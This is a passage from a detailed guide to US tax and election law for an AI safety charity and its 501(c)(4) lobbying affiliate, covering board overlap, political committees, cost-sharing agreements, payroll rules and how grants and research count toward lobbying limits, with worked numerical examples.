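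The IRS training text is nonbinding staff guidance, and the agency posts such materials with the warning "Under no circumstances should the contents be used or cited as authority". A charity in a dispute with the IRS would have to rely on the statute, the regulations and cases such as *Regan* and *Moline*. Lawyers still use the text because the IRS has published so little else on affiliates, and a pair that ignored the four conditions would have trouble finding another basis for claiming that its two organizations are separate.

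### Who sits on the boards

The organizations can still choose among several designs for their boards.

| Design | What it secures | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| One organization appoints the other's board | It can replace directors who abandon the common mission | Its control is on paper, where a litigant or the IRS can point to it |
| Identical boards | The same people set the direction of both | Nobody independent can approve dealings between the two |
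| Partial overlap | Some common direction, plus independent directors | The boards may disagree, and shared directors still have conflicts of interest |
| No overlap | The strongest evidence of separateness | Either organization may drift from the mission |

Under tax law, a charity may control a (c)(4) that lobbies, and a (c)(4) may control a charity if it does not use that control for its own benefit, for instance by making the charity pay it inflated rent. The Tax Court took this approach in 1996 to a museum on the campus of Bob Jones University. The university was not tax-exempt, and its officials held two of the five seats on the museum's board and three of its four offices. The court still found the museum exempt, because control would matter only if the museum made unreasonable payments to the university.

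Nonprofit Law Blog's *Affiliated Organizations* warns of liability as well as attribution. If an AI developer won a $2 million defamation suit over an advertisement by a (c)(4) that had only $300,000, the developer might try to collect the rest from the charity by arguing that the two are really one organization. The charity's power to appoint the (c)(4)'s directors would not normally make it liable by itself. The developer's argument would be much stronger if the charity also ran the (c)(4) from day to day or mixed the two organizations' money.

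A federal court noted in 1973 that the IRS had accepted identical directors and officers at the American Civil Liberties Union and its affiliated charity. Schadler and Ratliff see little risk in sharing a board this way when the (c)(4) lobbies but stays out of elections. The practical problem arises when the two organizations do business with each other. If the charity sublets office space to the (c)(4), the same people negotiate the rent for both landlord and tenant, and they owe a duty of loyalty to each.

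Partial overlap can solve this problem. Suppose the charity has seven directors, the (c)(4) has five, and three people serve on both boards. Those three are a majority of the (c)(4)'s board, so they can keep it to the common mission. They are a minority of the charity's board, so when it votes on the cost-sharing agreement, they can step aside and leave the decision to the other four directors, who owe no duty to the (c)(4). If the charity had five directors and the (c)(4) had seven, only two charity directors would be free to vote.

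The 1973 case *Center on Corporate Responsibility v. Shultz* involved a similar design. All four directors of a taxable company sat on the 16-member board of a charity with a similar name and goals. The company took part in shareholder fights that the IRS thought improper for a charity. The two shared an office and some staff, and the company apparently repaid its part of the costs. The court held that the charity was tax-exempt, noting that the organizations had separate bank accounts and presented themselves to the public as separate.

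If the (c)(4) will take part in elections, Schadler and Ratliff recommend that at least some of the charity's directors, and ideally a majority, have no seat on the (c)(4)'s board. This is a precaution, not a legal requirement. Thomas and Kindell write that common officials do not prove coordination and that structure alone will rarely show that a charity directed its affiliate's campaign work. But a charity with an independent majority has a simple answer if anyone asks who was in charge. Adding two or three outside directors takes little effort, so an AI safety group that plans to endorse candidates should do it from the start.

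Boards with no members in common give the best protection against attribution, but their goals can diverge. A (c)(4) founded to promote safety testing might later have directors who would rather campaign against data centers, and the public would still associate it with the charity. The charity can guard against this by owning the shared name and licensing it to the (c)(4) on conditions. If the (c)(4) changes its priorities, the charity can then withdraw the name, even though it has no power over the board. Directors of each organization can also attend the other's meetings as guests, except for closed sessions.

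The accounting firm Marcum (2024) says the amount of overlap depends on how much control the parent wants, but each organization must have a working board and management that serve that organization. A (c)(4) board that meets once a year to ratify the charity's decisions would satisfy the bylaws but not this requirement.

### Minutes, letterhead and names

When two boards share members, the minutes may be the only evidence of which board made a decision. Schadler and Ratliff describe a (c)(4) board that meets in the morning and adjourns before the directors who also serve on the charity's board begin a second meeting. Each meeting has its own minutes. The directors can hold both meetings on the same day in the same room, as long as they finish one organization's business before starting the other's.

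The charity's minutes need particular care. Its officers' and directors' time is one of its assets, so any record of them planning campaign work is evidence that the charity took part in it. An entry such as "The board agreed that the Action Fund should endorse Representative Smith" is ordinary in the (c)(4)'s minutes, but if it appears in the charity's minutes, the charity could lose its exemption. Memos and emails that people write as charity officials create the same risk. The directors should leave the subject for the (c)(4)'s meeting rather than edit the charity's minutes afterward.

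Someone who is president of both organizations has to show which one she is acting for. If she asks a senator on the (c)(4)'s behalf to vote for the testing bill, she should write from the (c)(4)'s email account or on its letterhead, sign as its president, and record the hours on its timesheet. If she sends the same senator the charity's new study without urging a vote, she can sign as president of the charity.

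Thomas and Kindell list acts that would ordinarily count as the charity's own. They include letters on its stationery, letters signed with a charity title, acts its board has authorized, statements by its usual spokespeople in its publications or on its website, and statements by its officials at its official events. The president in this example therefore should not endorse a candidate at the charity's annual conference, even if she first says she is speaking for herself. She can endorse a candidate as president of the (c)(4) at the (c)(4)'s own event.

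Outsiders may still confuse the two organizations. UT Law CLE's *Summary of Issues for Affiliated Organizations*, a checklist for lawyers, warns that a newspaper may attribute a (c)(4)'s endorsement to a charity with a similar name. The IRS has tolerated similar names, although lending a charity's valuable reputation to a new organization is arguably a subsidy. Schadler and Ratliff advise choosing names that people can tell apart and avoiding identical acronyms. Shared staff sometimes carry business cards that list both organizations and their position in each.

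### Adding a political committee

Some pairs add a third organization, a political committee (PAC), which is exempt under section 527 of the tax code and exists mainly to influence elections. The (c)(4) may set up a PAC, but the charity generally may not, because the PAC would intervene in campaigns, which the charity itself is forbidden to do. A charity may set up a committee that seeks only to influence the selection of federal judges, because that counts as lobbying rather than campaign intervention.

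A (c)(4) can pay for its own advertisements supporting a candidate, but if it is incorporated, it cannot give money to a federal candidate. A committee it sets up can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election once the committee has been registered for six months, has received money from more than 50 people and has supported at least five candidates. The (c)(4) may pay the committee's administrative and fundraising costs, but the money for candidates must come from a limited group of individuals connected with the (c)(4), who may each give up to $5,000 a year.

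A committee can also reduce a (c)(4)'s taxes. A (c)(4) that spends money directly on campaigns owes tax on that spending, up to the amount of its investment income. If it earns $40,000 from investments and spends $100,000 on campaigns, it owes tax on $40,000, or about $8,400 at the 21 percent corporate rate. A young AI safety group that keeps its money in a checking account would owe almost nothing, so the tax alone is no reason for it to form a committee.

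People who work for a charity keep their own political rights and may found a committee as individuals. Thomas and Kindell set three requirements for this:

- The charity has no formal control over the committee. It cannot appoint or approve the committee's board, and neither organization's governing documents can make the charity's directors the committee's directors automatically.
- None of the charity's assets go into the committee. This covers its name and reputation as well as its money, staff and offices. If the two share staff or equipment, the committee must pay its full part of the cost. It may rent the charity's mailing list only at a fair price, and only if the charity offers the list to every other candidate and political organization on equal terms.
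- The officials really are acting as individuals, without the charity's letterhead, titles, events or approval.

Even then, the charity can get into trouble by coordinating with the committee, for example by raising funds jointly or timing a report's release to fit the committee's advertisements. A researcher at an AI safety charity could start a committee with friends, on her own laptop and in her own time, but she couldn't announce it in the charity's newsletter.

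A committee founded by individuals should not use the charity's name. If the (c)(4) sets up the committee, federal election rules require the committee's name to include the (c)(4)'s, even if that name resembles the charity's. Thomas and Kindell accept the resemblance because the name belongs to the (c)(4).

Thomas and Kindell approve three ways of arranging a charity, a (c)(4) and a political committee:

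- **No parent.** None of the three controls another, though they may have directors in common.
- **(c)(4) as parent.** The (c)(4) controls the charity and also sets up the committee. The facts have to show that the committee came from the (c)(4) and not from the charity.
- **Charity as parent.** The charity controls the (c)(4), which sets up the committee. The IRS will not attribute the campaign work to the charity unless the (c)(4) uses the charity's resources for it or the charity directs it.

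If the charity is the parent, its directors may oversee the (c)(4)'s mission and must check how it spends any grant from the charity, but they must stay out of its election decisions. That is hard to demonstrate if the same people sit on both boards. The IRS also cast some doubt on having a charity as the parent in a 2020 private ruling against a charity whose for-profit subsidiary ran a political committee. Schadler and Ratliff think the ruling conflicts with established law, and add that it is not a precedent and that a wholly owned company differs from the usual (c)(4). An AI safety group that expects to need a political committee can avoid this legal uncertainty by making the (c)(4) the parent, or by giving neither organization the power to appoint the other's board.

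## Sharing staff and offices and dividing the costs

A new (c)(4) can rarely afford its own office, payroll and bookkeeper, so it usually shares the charity's. Two of the four IRS conditions for treating affiliates as separate require the pair to divide the cost of shared staff and other resources reasonably. The IRS gives little guidance on how to do this, so each pair works out its own method and writes it into a cost-sharing agreement.

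### Who employs the staff

According to Alliance for Justice's *Sample Agreement*, the charity can employ everyone who works for the (c)(4), or vice versa. The two organizations can also employ the same person, each for part of the week.

| Employer | How the money moves | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | It pays the full salary and bills the (c)(4) | An established charity already has a payroll and benefits | The charity pays first and has to collect, and the arrangement is risky for campaign work |
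| (c)(4) | It pays the full salary and bills the charity, at cost or less | Charity staff do no lobbying or campaign work for the (c)(4) | The (c)(4) needs enough nondeductible money to meet the payroll |
| Both | Each pays for the hours it uses | It is clearer whose work the person is doing | Two employers, two sets of benefits |

In most pairs that begin with a charity, the charity employs the staff. It should charge the (c)(4) at least the full cost, including benefits, of the time they spend on the (c)(4)'s work. Nonprofit Law Blog cautions that these payments could be taxable as unrelated business income. The tax applies only to profit, so a charity that charges only its costs should owe little or nothing. Hiring out staff is generally not a charitable activity, and CAPLAW (2021), a legal adviser to local antipoverty agencies, warns charities not to let it become a substantial part of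 what they do. A charity that lends out fewer than one in eight of its staff is probably safe.

A pair that does a lot of campaign work may prefer to make the (c)(4) the main employer. According to National Law Review, there is generally no problem if a (c)(4)'s employees work for the charity at a fair price or less. The charity must still check the bills, because overpaying would subsidize the (c)(4).

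If both organizations employ the same person, one might hire her for 30 hours a week and the other for 10. Each provides benefits under its own policy, so the 10-hour job may come with none. If the two organizations share control over an employee's work, both may be responsible for overtime. An assistant who works 30 hours a week for the charity and 15 for the (c)(4) may then be owed five hours of overtime, although neither job is full-time. CAPLAW adds that an organization must treat its officers as employees, so a chief financial officer who serves both organizations should be an employee of both.

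### The common paymaster rule

An employer pays Social Security tax of 6.2 percent on each employee's wages up to an annual maximum. The maximum is $184,500 in 2026 and will be $192,300 in 2027, according to ABC News' *Social Security Administration says cost-of-living adjustment will rise 3.6% in 2027* (2026). Two employers who share an employee can together owe more tax than a single employer would on the same total wages, because each applies the maximum separately.

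If a chief executive earns $150,000 from a charity and $100,000 from its (c)(4) in 2026, neither wage reaches the Social Security maximum, so the two employers together pay 6.2 percent of $250,000, or $15,500. A single employer would pay only $11,439. The executive also has too much tax withheld from her wages. She can claim the excess back on her tax return, but her employers cannot recover the extra tax they paid.

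The common paymaster rule lets two related organizations avoid the extra $4,061 by having one of them pay all of her wages and calculate the tax as if it were her only employer. In 2027 the saving on the same wages will be about $3,577. The rule saves nothing on Medicare tax, which has no wage maximum, or on anyone whose combined wages are below the Social Security maximum. A pair does not need the rule if only the charity employs her and bills the (c)(4) for her time, since she then has only one employer.

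J. J. Keller's *Concurrent employment by related corporations with common paymaster* (2025) reproduces the regulation. Nonprofits are related for a whole calendar quarter if they meet any of these tests at some point in it:

- At least half of one organization's directors sit on the other's board, or the people who hold at least half the votes for one board hold more than half the votes for the other.
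- At least half of one organization's officers are also officers of the other.
- At least 30 percent of one organization's employees are also employees of the other.

Another test, based on stock ownership, rarely matters to nonprofits. In the earlier example of a seven-member charity board and a five-member (c)(4) board with three directors in common, the pair passes the first test because those three are 60 percent of the (c)(4)'s board. A pair with entirely separate boards can still qualify through shared staff. For example, if one of the (c)(4)'s three employees also works for the charity, the (c)(4) shares 33 percent of its employees.

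The employee must have a real job with both organizations. The regulation presumes that someone who does no substantial work for an organization is not its employee. The paymaster must be one of her employers, and it is liable for all the tax on the wages it pays. If it fails to pay the tax, the other organization is liable for its own share.

Charities are exempt from federal unemployment tax but (c)(4)s are not, so a charity that acts as paymaster must file Form 940 and pay the tax on wages for (c)(4) work. The IRS says that whichever organization pays this tax should also pay the state unemployment tax. If one organization pays the federal tax and the other pays the state tax, neither can take the usual credit for the state tax, so the federal tax is due at the full rate.

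A common paymaster simplifies payroll, but it does not change which organization should bear the cost. If the charity pays the executive's whole $250,000, it still has to recover $100,000 from the (c)(4), plus the (c)(4)'s share of payroll taxes and benefits. The IRS tells its examiners to seek advice if the wages transferred between two organizations look too large, or if the money does not seem to be for wages.

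### Hiring out charity staff for campaign work

Either organization can employ the staff who do research and lobbying, as long as the costs are billed correctly. Lawyers disagree about whether a charity's staff may do campaign work for its (c)(4). Nonprofit Law Blog describes an aggressive view that a charity may provide any service to its (c)(4) if the (c)(4) pays a fair price. On the conservative view, a charity may not sell a service that it could not perform for itself. For example, it could not hire out its communications manager to a Senate candidate at any price, so it should not hire her out to a (c)(4) that wants her to promote the candidate.

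The aggressive view relies partly on *Regan*, but that case was about lobbying, which a charity may do in moderation with its own money, so it does not show that a charity may do campaign work if someone else pays for it. The IRS training text by Thomas and Kindell supports the view better, because it allows a charity to share staff with a political committee if the committee pays its full share of the cost.

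The IRS took the conservative view in its 2020 private ruling on a hospital charity (Ezel, *Private Letter Ruling 202005020 Released January 31, 2020 Denied*). A company owned by the charity planned to set up a political committee, and the charity's employees would be the only staff of both the company and the committee. They would record their time, and the company would repay all direct costs plus 20 percent for overhead. The IRS concluded that the charity would be intervening in campaigns even if it were fully reimbursed. It compared the plan to a charity president endorsing a candidate in the charity's newsletter, which counts as the charity's endorsement even if the president pays for the space himself.

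The charity had tried to deal with this in the contract, under which its staff "shall be considered employees" of the company while they worked for it. The IRS was not persuaded. The contract also made the charity responsible for the quality of the work, and most of the company's directors were charity employees, so the charity seemed likely to direct the staff. The IRS also noted that the contract did not rule out services that charities are barred from providing.

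Several law firms criticized the ruling. Foley & Lardner's *IRS Rules that PAC Sponsored by...* (2020) points out that the ruling cites neither *Regan* nor *Moline*, the case that requires the IRS to respect a corporation that does real business. That is a strong objection to treating everything the committee did as the charity's act, but a weaker one to the IRS's other finding, that the charity intervened by supplying the labor. Even if the company is entirely separate, the people doing the campaign work can still be the charity's own staff.

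The IRS has not been consistent. In a 2011 private ruling, described in National Law Review, it accepted a very similar cost-sharing agreement between a hospital charity and a (c)(4) that ran two political committees and drew most of its directors from the charity or its related organizations. The 2020 plan was unusual in some ways. For example, the charity would have complete control of the company and would prepare a list of its own employees specifically for political fundraising. According to Venable's *IRS Private Letter Ruling on Nonprofit and PAC Raises Concerns* (2020), an IRS attorney later said that the result depended heavily on the facts and that the agency had doubted the promised separation. Neither ruling is a precedent for other organizations.

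An AI safety group can easily avoid this uncertainty. Its (c)(4) can employ people directly for the hours they spend on elections, or it can hire a consultant. Someone acting only for the (c)(4) should supervise the work, and the cost-sharing agreement should bar charity staff from doing campaign work under it.

### What goes into a cost-sharing agreement

A cost-sharing agreement usually covers staff, office space, equipment, overhead and trademarks, according to a primer from the New Left Accelerator (NLA), which advises nonprofits that run several legal entities. Many also cover mailing lists and websites. The primer recommends putting one person in charge of carrying out the agreement and reviewing it every year. The review is especially useful before an election year, when staff are likely to spend more time on the (c)(4).

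The agreement should require timesheets. CAPLAW recommends that shared employees work fixed days for each organization where possible, such as Monday, Thursday and Friday for the charity and Tuesday and Wednesday for the (c)(4). They should submit timesheets every week and use each organization's own email and phone for its work. Billing should follow the hours people actually work rather than the planned schedule. If a senator's office calls on Thursday about a bill and the policy director spends the afternoon on it for the (c)(4), those hours belong on the (c)(4)'s timesheet.

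If everyone shares the whole office, the organizations can divide the rent by staff time, so a (c)(4) that takes up 25 percent of staff time pays 25 percent of the rent. Dividing it is harder when some rooms belong to one organization. Nonprofit Law Blog gives the example of a charity that has 50 percent of the space to itself and a (c)(4) that has 10 percent, with the other 40 percent in common. If they split the common space equally, the (c)(4) pays 30 percent of the total rent, or $36,000 if the rent is $120,000. If they divide the common space in proportion to their private space, the (c)(4) pays for a sixth of it, and its total falls to $20,000. The choice between these methods should depend on actual use. For example, a (c)(4) that holds half the meetings in a shared conference room should pay for more than a sixth of that room.

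The charity should also read its own lease, since it may need the landlord's permission to sublet.

Overhead includes utilities, insurance, office supplies, software, internet access, subscriptions, equipment and some legal fees. Splitting most of these by percentage is convenient, but charging some costs directly is more accurate. Each trip can be charged to the organization it was for, and each organization can hire a shared consultant under its own contract. An AI safety charity may also have large computing bills for its experiments. If the (c)(4) has no use for the experiments, these bills should stay out of the shared overhead, or they will inflate the (c)(4)'s share.

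The agreement should set a date for payment, because until the (c)(4) pays, the charity is in effect lending it money without interest. Alliance for Justice suggests that a (c)(4) should generally repay the charity within 30 to 60 days, but notes that the IRS has given no clear rule. Many pairs settle monthly or quarterly. Some cautious pairs have the (c)(4) pay in advance, which also protects the charity if the (c)(4) runs out of money. A charity that keeps lending staff to a (c)(4) that has stopped paying is subsidizing it, even if the agreement requires payment.

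A charity's mailing list is an asset too, and Schadler and Ratliff say the charity should rent it to the (c)(4) at a fair price or exchange it for names of equal value. A list broker can estimate the price. Suppose a broker values one use of a charity's 50,000 names at $5,000. The (c)(4) can pay that, or it can hand over 20,000 equally valuable new names now and promise another 30,000 within an agreed time. If it cannot supply the rest, it owes the charity $3,000. Schadler and Ratliff advise more caution about exchanging lists with a political committee, because the charity would be supporting a campaign if the exchange turned out uneven.

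The charity may accept a list from the (c)(4) for nonpartisan work. It generally may not accept data on which candidates people prefer.

If the charity licenses its name or logo to the (c)(4), the agreement should set out the terms and bar the (c)(4) from using the logo on campaign material.

### A worked example

A charity has eight full-time employees and a (c)(4) affiliate with no staff of its own. Two of the eight do some work for the (c)(4). The policy director, who costs $180,000 a year including benefits and payroll taxes, spends 40 percent of her time on it. The communications manager costs $120,000 and spends 25 percent of his time on it. The charity also has $240,000 a year in shared overhead, including rent.

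The two organizations divide overhead by staff time. Two people give the (c)(4) 0.40 and 0.25 of a post, or 0.65 in total. That is 8.125 percent of the 8 posts across both organizations, so the (c)(4) pays 8.125 percent of the overhead.

| Cost | Calculation | The (c)(4) owes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy director | 40% × $180,000 | $72,000 |
| Communications manager | 25% × $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Shared overhead | 8.125% × $240,000 | $19,500 |
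| **Total** | | **$121,500** |

If the work is spread evenly over the year, the charity bills $10,125 each month. The percentages apply to each person's full cost, including holidays and sick leave, because otherwise the charity would pay for all the time off.

Other methods give different results for the overhead. The hospital charity in the 2020 ruling added 20 percent to its direct costs, which here would add $20,400 to the $102,000. The pair could also divide overhead by pay. If the other six employees cost $100,000 each, the whole staff costs $900,000, and the (c)(4)'s $102,000 is 11.3 percent of that, so its share of the overhead would be $27,200. This is more than it would owe if overhead were divided by staff time, because the two people it borrows are paid more than their colleagues. They take up no more room in the office, so staff time is a better basis for dividing rent. The pair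 should choose its method before the year begins, since a method picked afterward to get the lowest bill would be hard to defend as reasonable.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else works for the (c)(4). If one of the other six is an office manager who keeps the (c)(4)'s books, the bill must include her time too.

### Why it is safer for the (c)(4) to pay too much

Suppose the (c)(4) has paid the expected $121,500 by December, but timesheets show that the policy director spent 45 percent of her year on its work. The (c)(4)'s share of her cost rises to $81,000 and its share of overhead rises to 8.75 percent, or $21,000, which raises the total it should have paid to $132,000. It owes the charity another $10,500, which the charity cannot simply waive, because that would be a gift to an organization that lobbies.

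If she spent only 35 percent of the year on (c)(4) work, the correct bill is $111,000 and the (c)(4) has overpaid by $10,500. The charity can refund the money or keep it. CAPLAW explains that a (c)(4) may give money or staff time to a charity that shares its mission without endangering its own exemption. If the charity keeps the money, the two organizations should record it as a gift so that it does not look like profit from hiring out staff.

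A pair that is unsure of the correct figure should therefore round the (c)(4)'s bill up, but not by too much, because every extra dollar the (c)(4) pays the charity is a dollar it can't spend on lobbying.

### If the pair forgets the overhead

A pair can easily bill the (c)(4) for salaries but forget other shared costs, such as rent, because the charity would have rented the same office anyway. In the example, the (c)(4) would then pay $102,000 and receive a $19,500 subsidy from the charity.

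If the two employees were lobbying, the $19,500 counts as the charity's own lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations includes a similar example, in which a charity lends an executive to a (c)(4) for several weeks to help it prepare appeals to voters about a bill. The charity pays her salary, gives her an office and clerical help, and receives nothing in return. All of its spending on her assignment, including a share of the overhead, counts as grassroots lobbying.

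How much this matters depends on how close the charity is to its lobbying limits. The charity spends $900,000 on staff and $240,000 on overhead and gets $102,000 back, so it spends $1,038,000 of its own money. If all of that is for its exempt purposes and it has made the 501(h) election, it may spend up to $178,800 on lobbying, including up to $44,700 on grassroots lobbying.

- If it does no other lobbying, the $19,500 is well within either limit. The charity owes no tax, but it must report the amount as lobbying.
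- If it has already spent $170,000 on direct lobbying, the total is $189,500. That is $10,700 over the limit, and the 25 percent tax is $2,675.

A charity that sent no bill could face much more serious consequences. Its ceilings would be slightly higher, at $189,000 for all lobbying and $47,250 for grassroots lobbying, but it would have spent $121,500 on the (c)(4)'s work. If all of that was grassroots lobbying, the charity would owe $18,562.50 in tax. It would also lose its tax exemption if it did the same every year, because $121,500 is far above 150 percent of the grassroots ceiling.

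If the two employees were helping candidates, the charity has no allowance for it. Even $19,500 would break the ban on campaign intervention, and the IRS could revoke the charity's tax exemption. Under section 4955 of the tax code, the charity would also owe a tax of 10 percent of the spending, or $1,950, and managers who knowingly approved it could owe 2.5 percent, or $487.50. If the charity did not correct the mistake, it would owe a further $19,500, and managers who refused to help correct it could owe $9,750. To correct it, the charity would have to recover as much of the money as possible and take steps to prevent a repetition.

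If the (c)(4) paid the missing $19,500, the subsidy would end, but under the reasoning of the 2020 ruling that would not be enough, because the charity's employees would still have worked on a campaign. The IRS objected in that case to charity staff doing political work in the charity's offices during business hours, even if the charity was paid in full. The (c)(4) should have employed the director and the manager for those hours, under its own supervisor, and had them do the campaign work outside the charity's offices.

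## Passing money and research from the charity to its affiliate

A charity may also grant money to its (c)(4). Thomas and Kindell write that the charity should keep enough control over the grant to ensure the (c)(4) spends it on educational or other charitable work, or on lobbying within the charity's own limit. The (c)(4) may not spend any of it on election campaigns.

The terms of the grant determine how much of it counts as the charity's lobbying. Charities that have made the 501(h) election calculate this amount using a formula in Treasury Regulation 56.4911-3 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Public Charity Excise Taxes*, 2020), but other charities have no such formula.

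### Unrestricted and controlled grants

In a controlled grant, the charity limits the money to a specific non-lobbying project that furthers the charity's purposes, and keeps records showing that the (c)(4) spent it on that project. None of the grant counts as lobbying, no matter how much the (c)(4) lobbies with other money.

If the charity gives the money without restriction to a (c)(4) that lobbies, it has to count the grant in this order:

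1. The grant is grassroots lobbying, up to the amount that the (c)(4) spends on grassroots lobbying.
2. Any remainder is direct lobbying, up to the amount that the (c)(4) spends on direct lobbying.
3. Anything still left is not lobbying.

According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Lobbying & Grants to Non-501(c)(3) Entities*, this applies even if the (c)(4) paid for all its lobbying with money from other donors.

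Suppose a charity spends $1 million a year on its exempt purposes and does no lobbying of its own. It gives $200,000 to its (c)(4), which spends $60,000 on grassroots lobbying and $100,000 on direct lobbying. The charity's lobbying limit is $175,000, of which no more than $43,750 can go to grassroots lobbying.

| | Unrestricted grant | Controlled grant for research |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as grassroots lobbying | $60,000 | $0 |
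| Counts as direct lobbying | $100,000 | $0 |
| Does not count as lobbying | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Amount over the grassroots limit | $16,250 | $0 |
| Tax at 25 percent | $4,062.50 | $0 |

The unrestricted grant leaves the charity $15,000 under its overall ceiling but over its grassroots limit. The tax on the excess is small, but the charity would lose its exemption if its grassroots spending normally exceeded 150 percent of the limit, or $65,625. It would exceed that threshold if it made the same grant every year and spent another $10,000 a year on its own grassroots appeals.

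A smaller unrestricted grant can still exceed the grassroots lobbying limit. If the charity gave only $50,000, all of it would count as grassroots lobbying, and the charity would be $6,250 over that limit. It could spend the same $50,000 on its own meetings with legislators and stay well within its overall lobbying limit.

If a charity earmarks a grant for direct lobbying, the whole grant counts as grassroots lobbying except for whatever the charity can show was spent on direct lobbying. The regulation doesn't specify how this rule fits with the grassroots-first order when the (c)(4) does both kinds. A charity with lobbying allowance left can avoid the question by doing the direct lobbying itself.

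The controlled grant gives the (c)(4) no money for lobbying, so it has to raise the $160,000 elsewhere. But if the (c)(4) was going to pay for the research anyway, the grant frees an equal amount of its own money. The definition of a controlled grant covers only how the (c)(4) uses the grant, not how it uses the freed money. In most pairs the charity would do the research itself, so a controlled grant makes most sense when the (c)(4) employs the people who can do it.

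The $40,000 in the table that doesn't count as lobbying must still go to charitable work, and if the grant is unrestricted, the charity may have no records to prove that it did. The regulation expressly leaves open whether an uncontrolled grant is consistent with a charity's tax exemption. If the (c)(4) also endorses candidates, the charity should not give it unrestricted money.

For the wording of a controlled grant, a charity can borrow from the rules that private foundations must follow. Council on Foundations' *What is Expenditure Responsibility?* suggests that other charities may find those rules sensible, although they bind a public charity only when it makes certain grants from donor-advised funds. An officer of the (c)(4) would sign a letter that names the project and promises to:

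- return any money not spent on it
- report every year on spending and progress
- keep records and let the charity inspect them
- spend none of the grant on lobbying, elections or voter registration drives.

### Goods and services at a discount

The same order of counting applies when the charity gives the (c)(4) goods or services for less than they are worth. The amount counted is the greater of their cost and market value, minus what the (c)(4) pays. If the charity charges $2,000 for services worth $10,000, it has transferred $8,000.

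In one of the regulation's examples, a charity and a noncharity split the $100,000 cost of an employee equally, although he spends three-quarters of his time on the noncharity's work. The charity has therefore overpaid by $25,000. Because the noncharity spent $5,000 on grassroots lobbying and $25,000 on direct lobbying, the charity must report the $25,000 overpayment as $5,000 of grassroots lobbying and $20,000 of direct lobbying.

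This calculation does not depend on what the employee himself did. In the earlier example, a charity forgot to bill its (c)(4) for $19,500 of overhead. That $19,500 would count as the charity's lobbying if the (c)(4) had spent at least that much on an outside lobbying firm, even if the two shared employees had done no lobbying.

### When a foundation funds the charity

Private foundations face stricter rules because they have no lobbying allowance. A foundation can give a charity general support or fund a specific project that includes some lobbying. According to Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying What Funders Need Grantees to Know* (2024), a project grant may not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget.

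The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a $200,000 project with a $20,000 lobbying budget. A foundation can safely give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, it owes the penalty tax on $20,000. The IRS (2004) confirmed in an information letter that a foundation doesn't have to ask who will pay for the lobbying, so two foundations could each give $100,000 to this project.

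The foundation can rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In another of the regulation's examples, a charity tells a foundation that half of a project's $100,000 annual budget is for lobbying, but spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes no tax on its first payment of $40,000. It then learns about the overspending and pays another $40,000 the next year, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes tax on $30,000 of the second payment.

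Foundation money can reach the (c)(4) through the charity, but the charity has to decide to pass it on. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Grants to Organizations*, a foundation's grant to the charity doesn't count as a grant to the (c)(4) if the foundation doesn't earmark the money for the (c)(4) and has no written or oral agreement letting it choose who receives the money. The foundation may expect the (c)(4) to benefit, as long as the charity chooses the recipient "completely independently" of the foundation. The charity and the (c)(4) can share directors, because the rule requires independence only from the foundation.

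If a program officer and the charity's director agree on the phone that $100,000 of a grant will go to the (c)(4), the foundation has in effect made a grant to the (c)(4). As with a direct grant, it must look into the (c)(4)'s history and managers beforehand, get a signed promise not to lobby with the money, collect reports and report to the IRS. According to the IRS letter, a grant agreement needs a no-lobbying clause only if the recipient, or the organization for which the foundation earmarks the money, is not a public charity. A charity that receives general support can therefore ask the foundation to remove such a clause so that it can spend the grant on lobbying that the law allows.

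Community foundations, which raise money from the public for a particular area, are usually public charities. They can earmark grants for another charity's lobbying if they count the money against their own lobbying limits.

### Using the charity's research to lobby

A charity's research is often more useful to its (c)(4) than the charity's money. Publishing a study that meets the standard for nonpartisan analysis does not count as lobbying by the charity. Thomas and Kindell confirm that this can hold even if the (c)(4) uses the study to lobby, at the same time or later.

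Regulation 56.4911-2(b)(2)(v), the rule on later use, limits how a charity can pass research to its affiliate for lobbying. According to the IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), the rule was meant to stop charities from writing a "nonlobbying" document in favor of a bill and then immediately adding an appeal to the public, without affecting research that nobody had intended for lobbying.

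The current text in the eCFR covers only material that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A study of how often AI models deceive their testers is outside the rule if it mentions no bill or specific proposal. For material that the rule does cover, the cost becomes grassroots lobbying only if someone later sends it out with a direct appeal to contact legislators, and only if it also fails these tests:

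- **Purpose.** The cost does not count if the charity's primary purpose in preparing the material was something other than lobbying.
- **Prior distribution.** The charity automatically passes the purpose test if it distributes the material substantially, without the appeal, before or at the same time as the lobbying use. For nonpartisan research, "substantially" depends mainly on how the charity and similar organizations normally distribute such work. One-sided material must reach at least as many people without the appeal as with it.
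- **Time.** Only costs that the charity paid less than six months before the first lobbying use can count.

If the charity hasn't distributed the material widely enough, the IRS looks at all the circumstances, including who used it, to judge whether the charity intended it for lobbying. When an unrelated organization uses the material to lobby, the IRS needs clear and convincing evidence of that intent, including evidence that the two cooperated or colluded. This protection doesn't apply when the organization is related to the charity, as a (c)(4) affiliate almost certainly would be. A pair should therefore rely on prior distribution rather than on arguments about what the charity intended.

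Under the regulation, how an organization distributes a report can determine whether the report's cost counts as lobbying. In one example, an organization spends $5,000 on a fair report about illegal drugs, mainly for use in a lobbying campaign. It keeps copies at its office but doesn't promote them, then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. Both the $5,000 and the cost of the mailing count as grassroots lobbying. In a second version, the organization first sends the report to universities and newspapers and advertises it in its newsletter. Only the costs of the mailing and the letter then count, even though the organization planned the campaign from the beginning.

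### A report on AI risk that later supports a bill

Suppose an AI safety charity pays $120,000 for a fair report on the risks of advanced AI, with $80,000 paid from January through March and $40,000 in April and May. The report concludes that Congress should pass the outside-testing bill. The charity's (c)(4) later emails the report to 50,000 people and asks them to call their senators.

| What happens | Charity's grassroots lobbying |
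|---|---|
| The charity releases the report in June in its usual way, and the (c)(4) sends its email on October 1 | $0 |
| The charity never releases the report, and the (c)(4) sends its email on October 1 | Probably $40,000 |
| The charity never releases the report, and the (c)(4) sends its email on December 1 | $0 |
| The (c)(4) uses the report only in meetings with senators | $0 |

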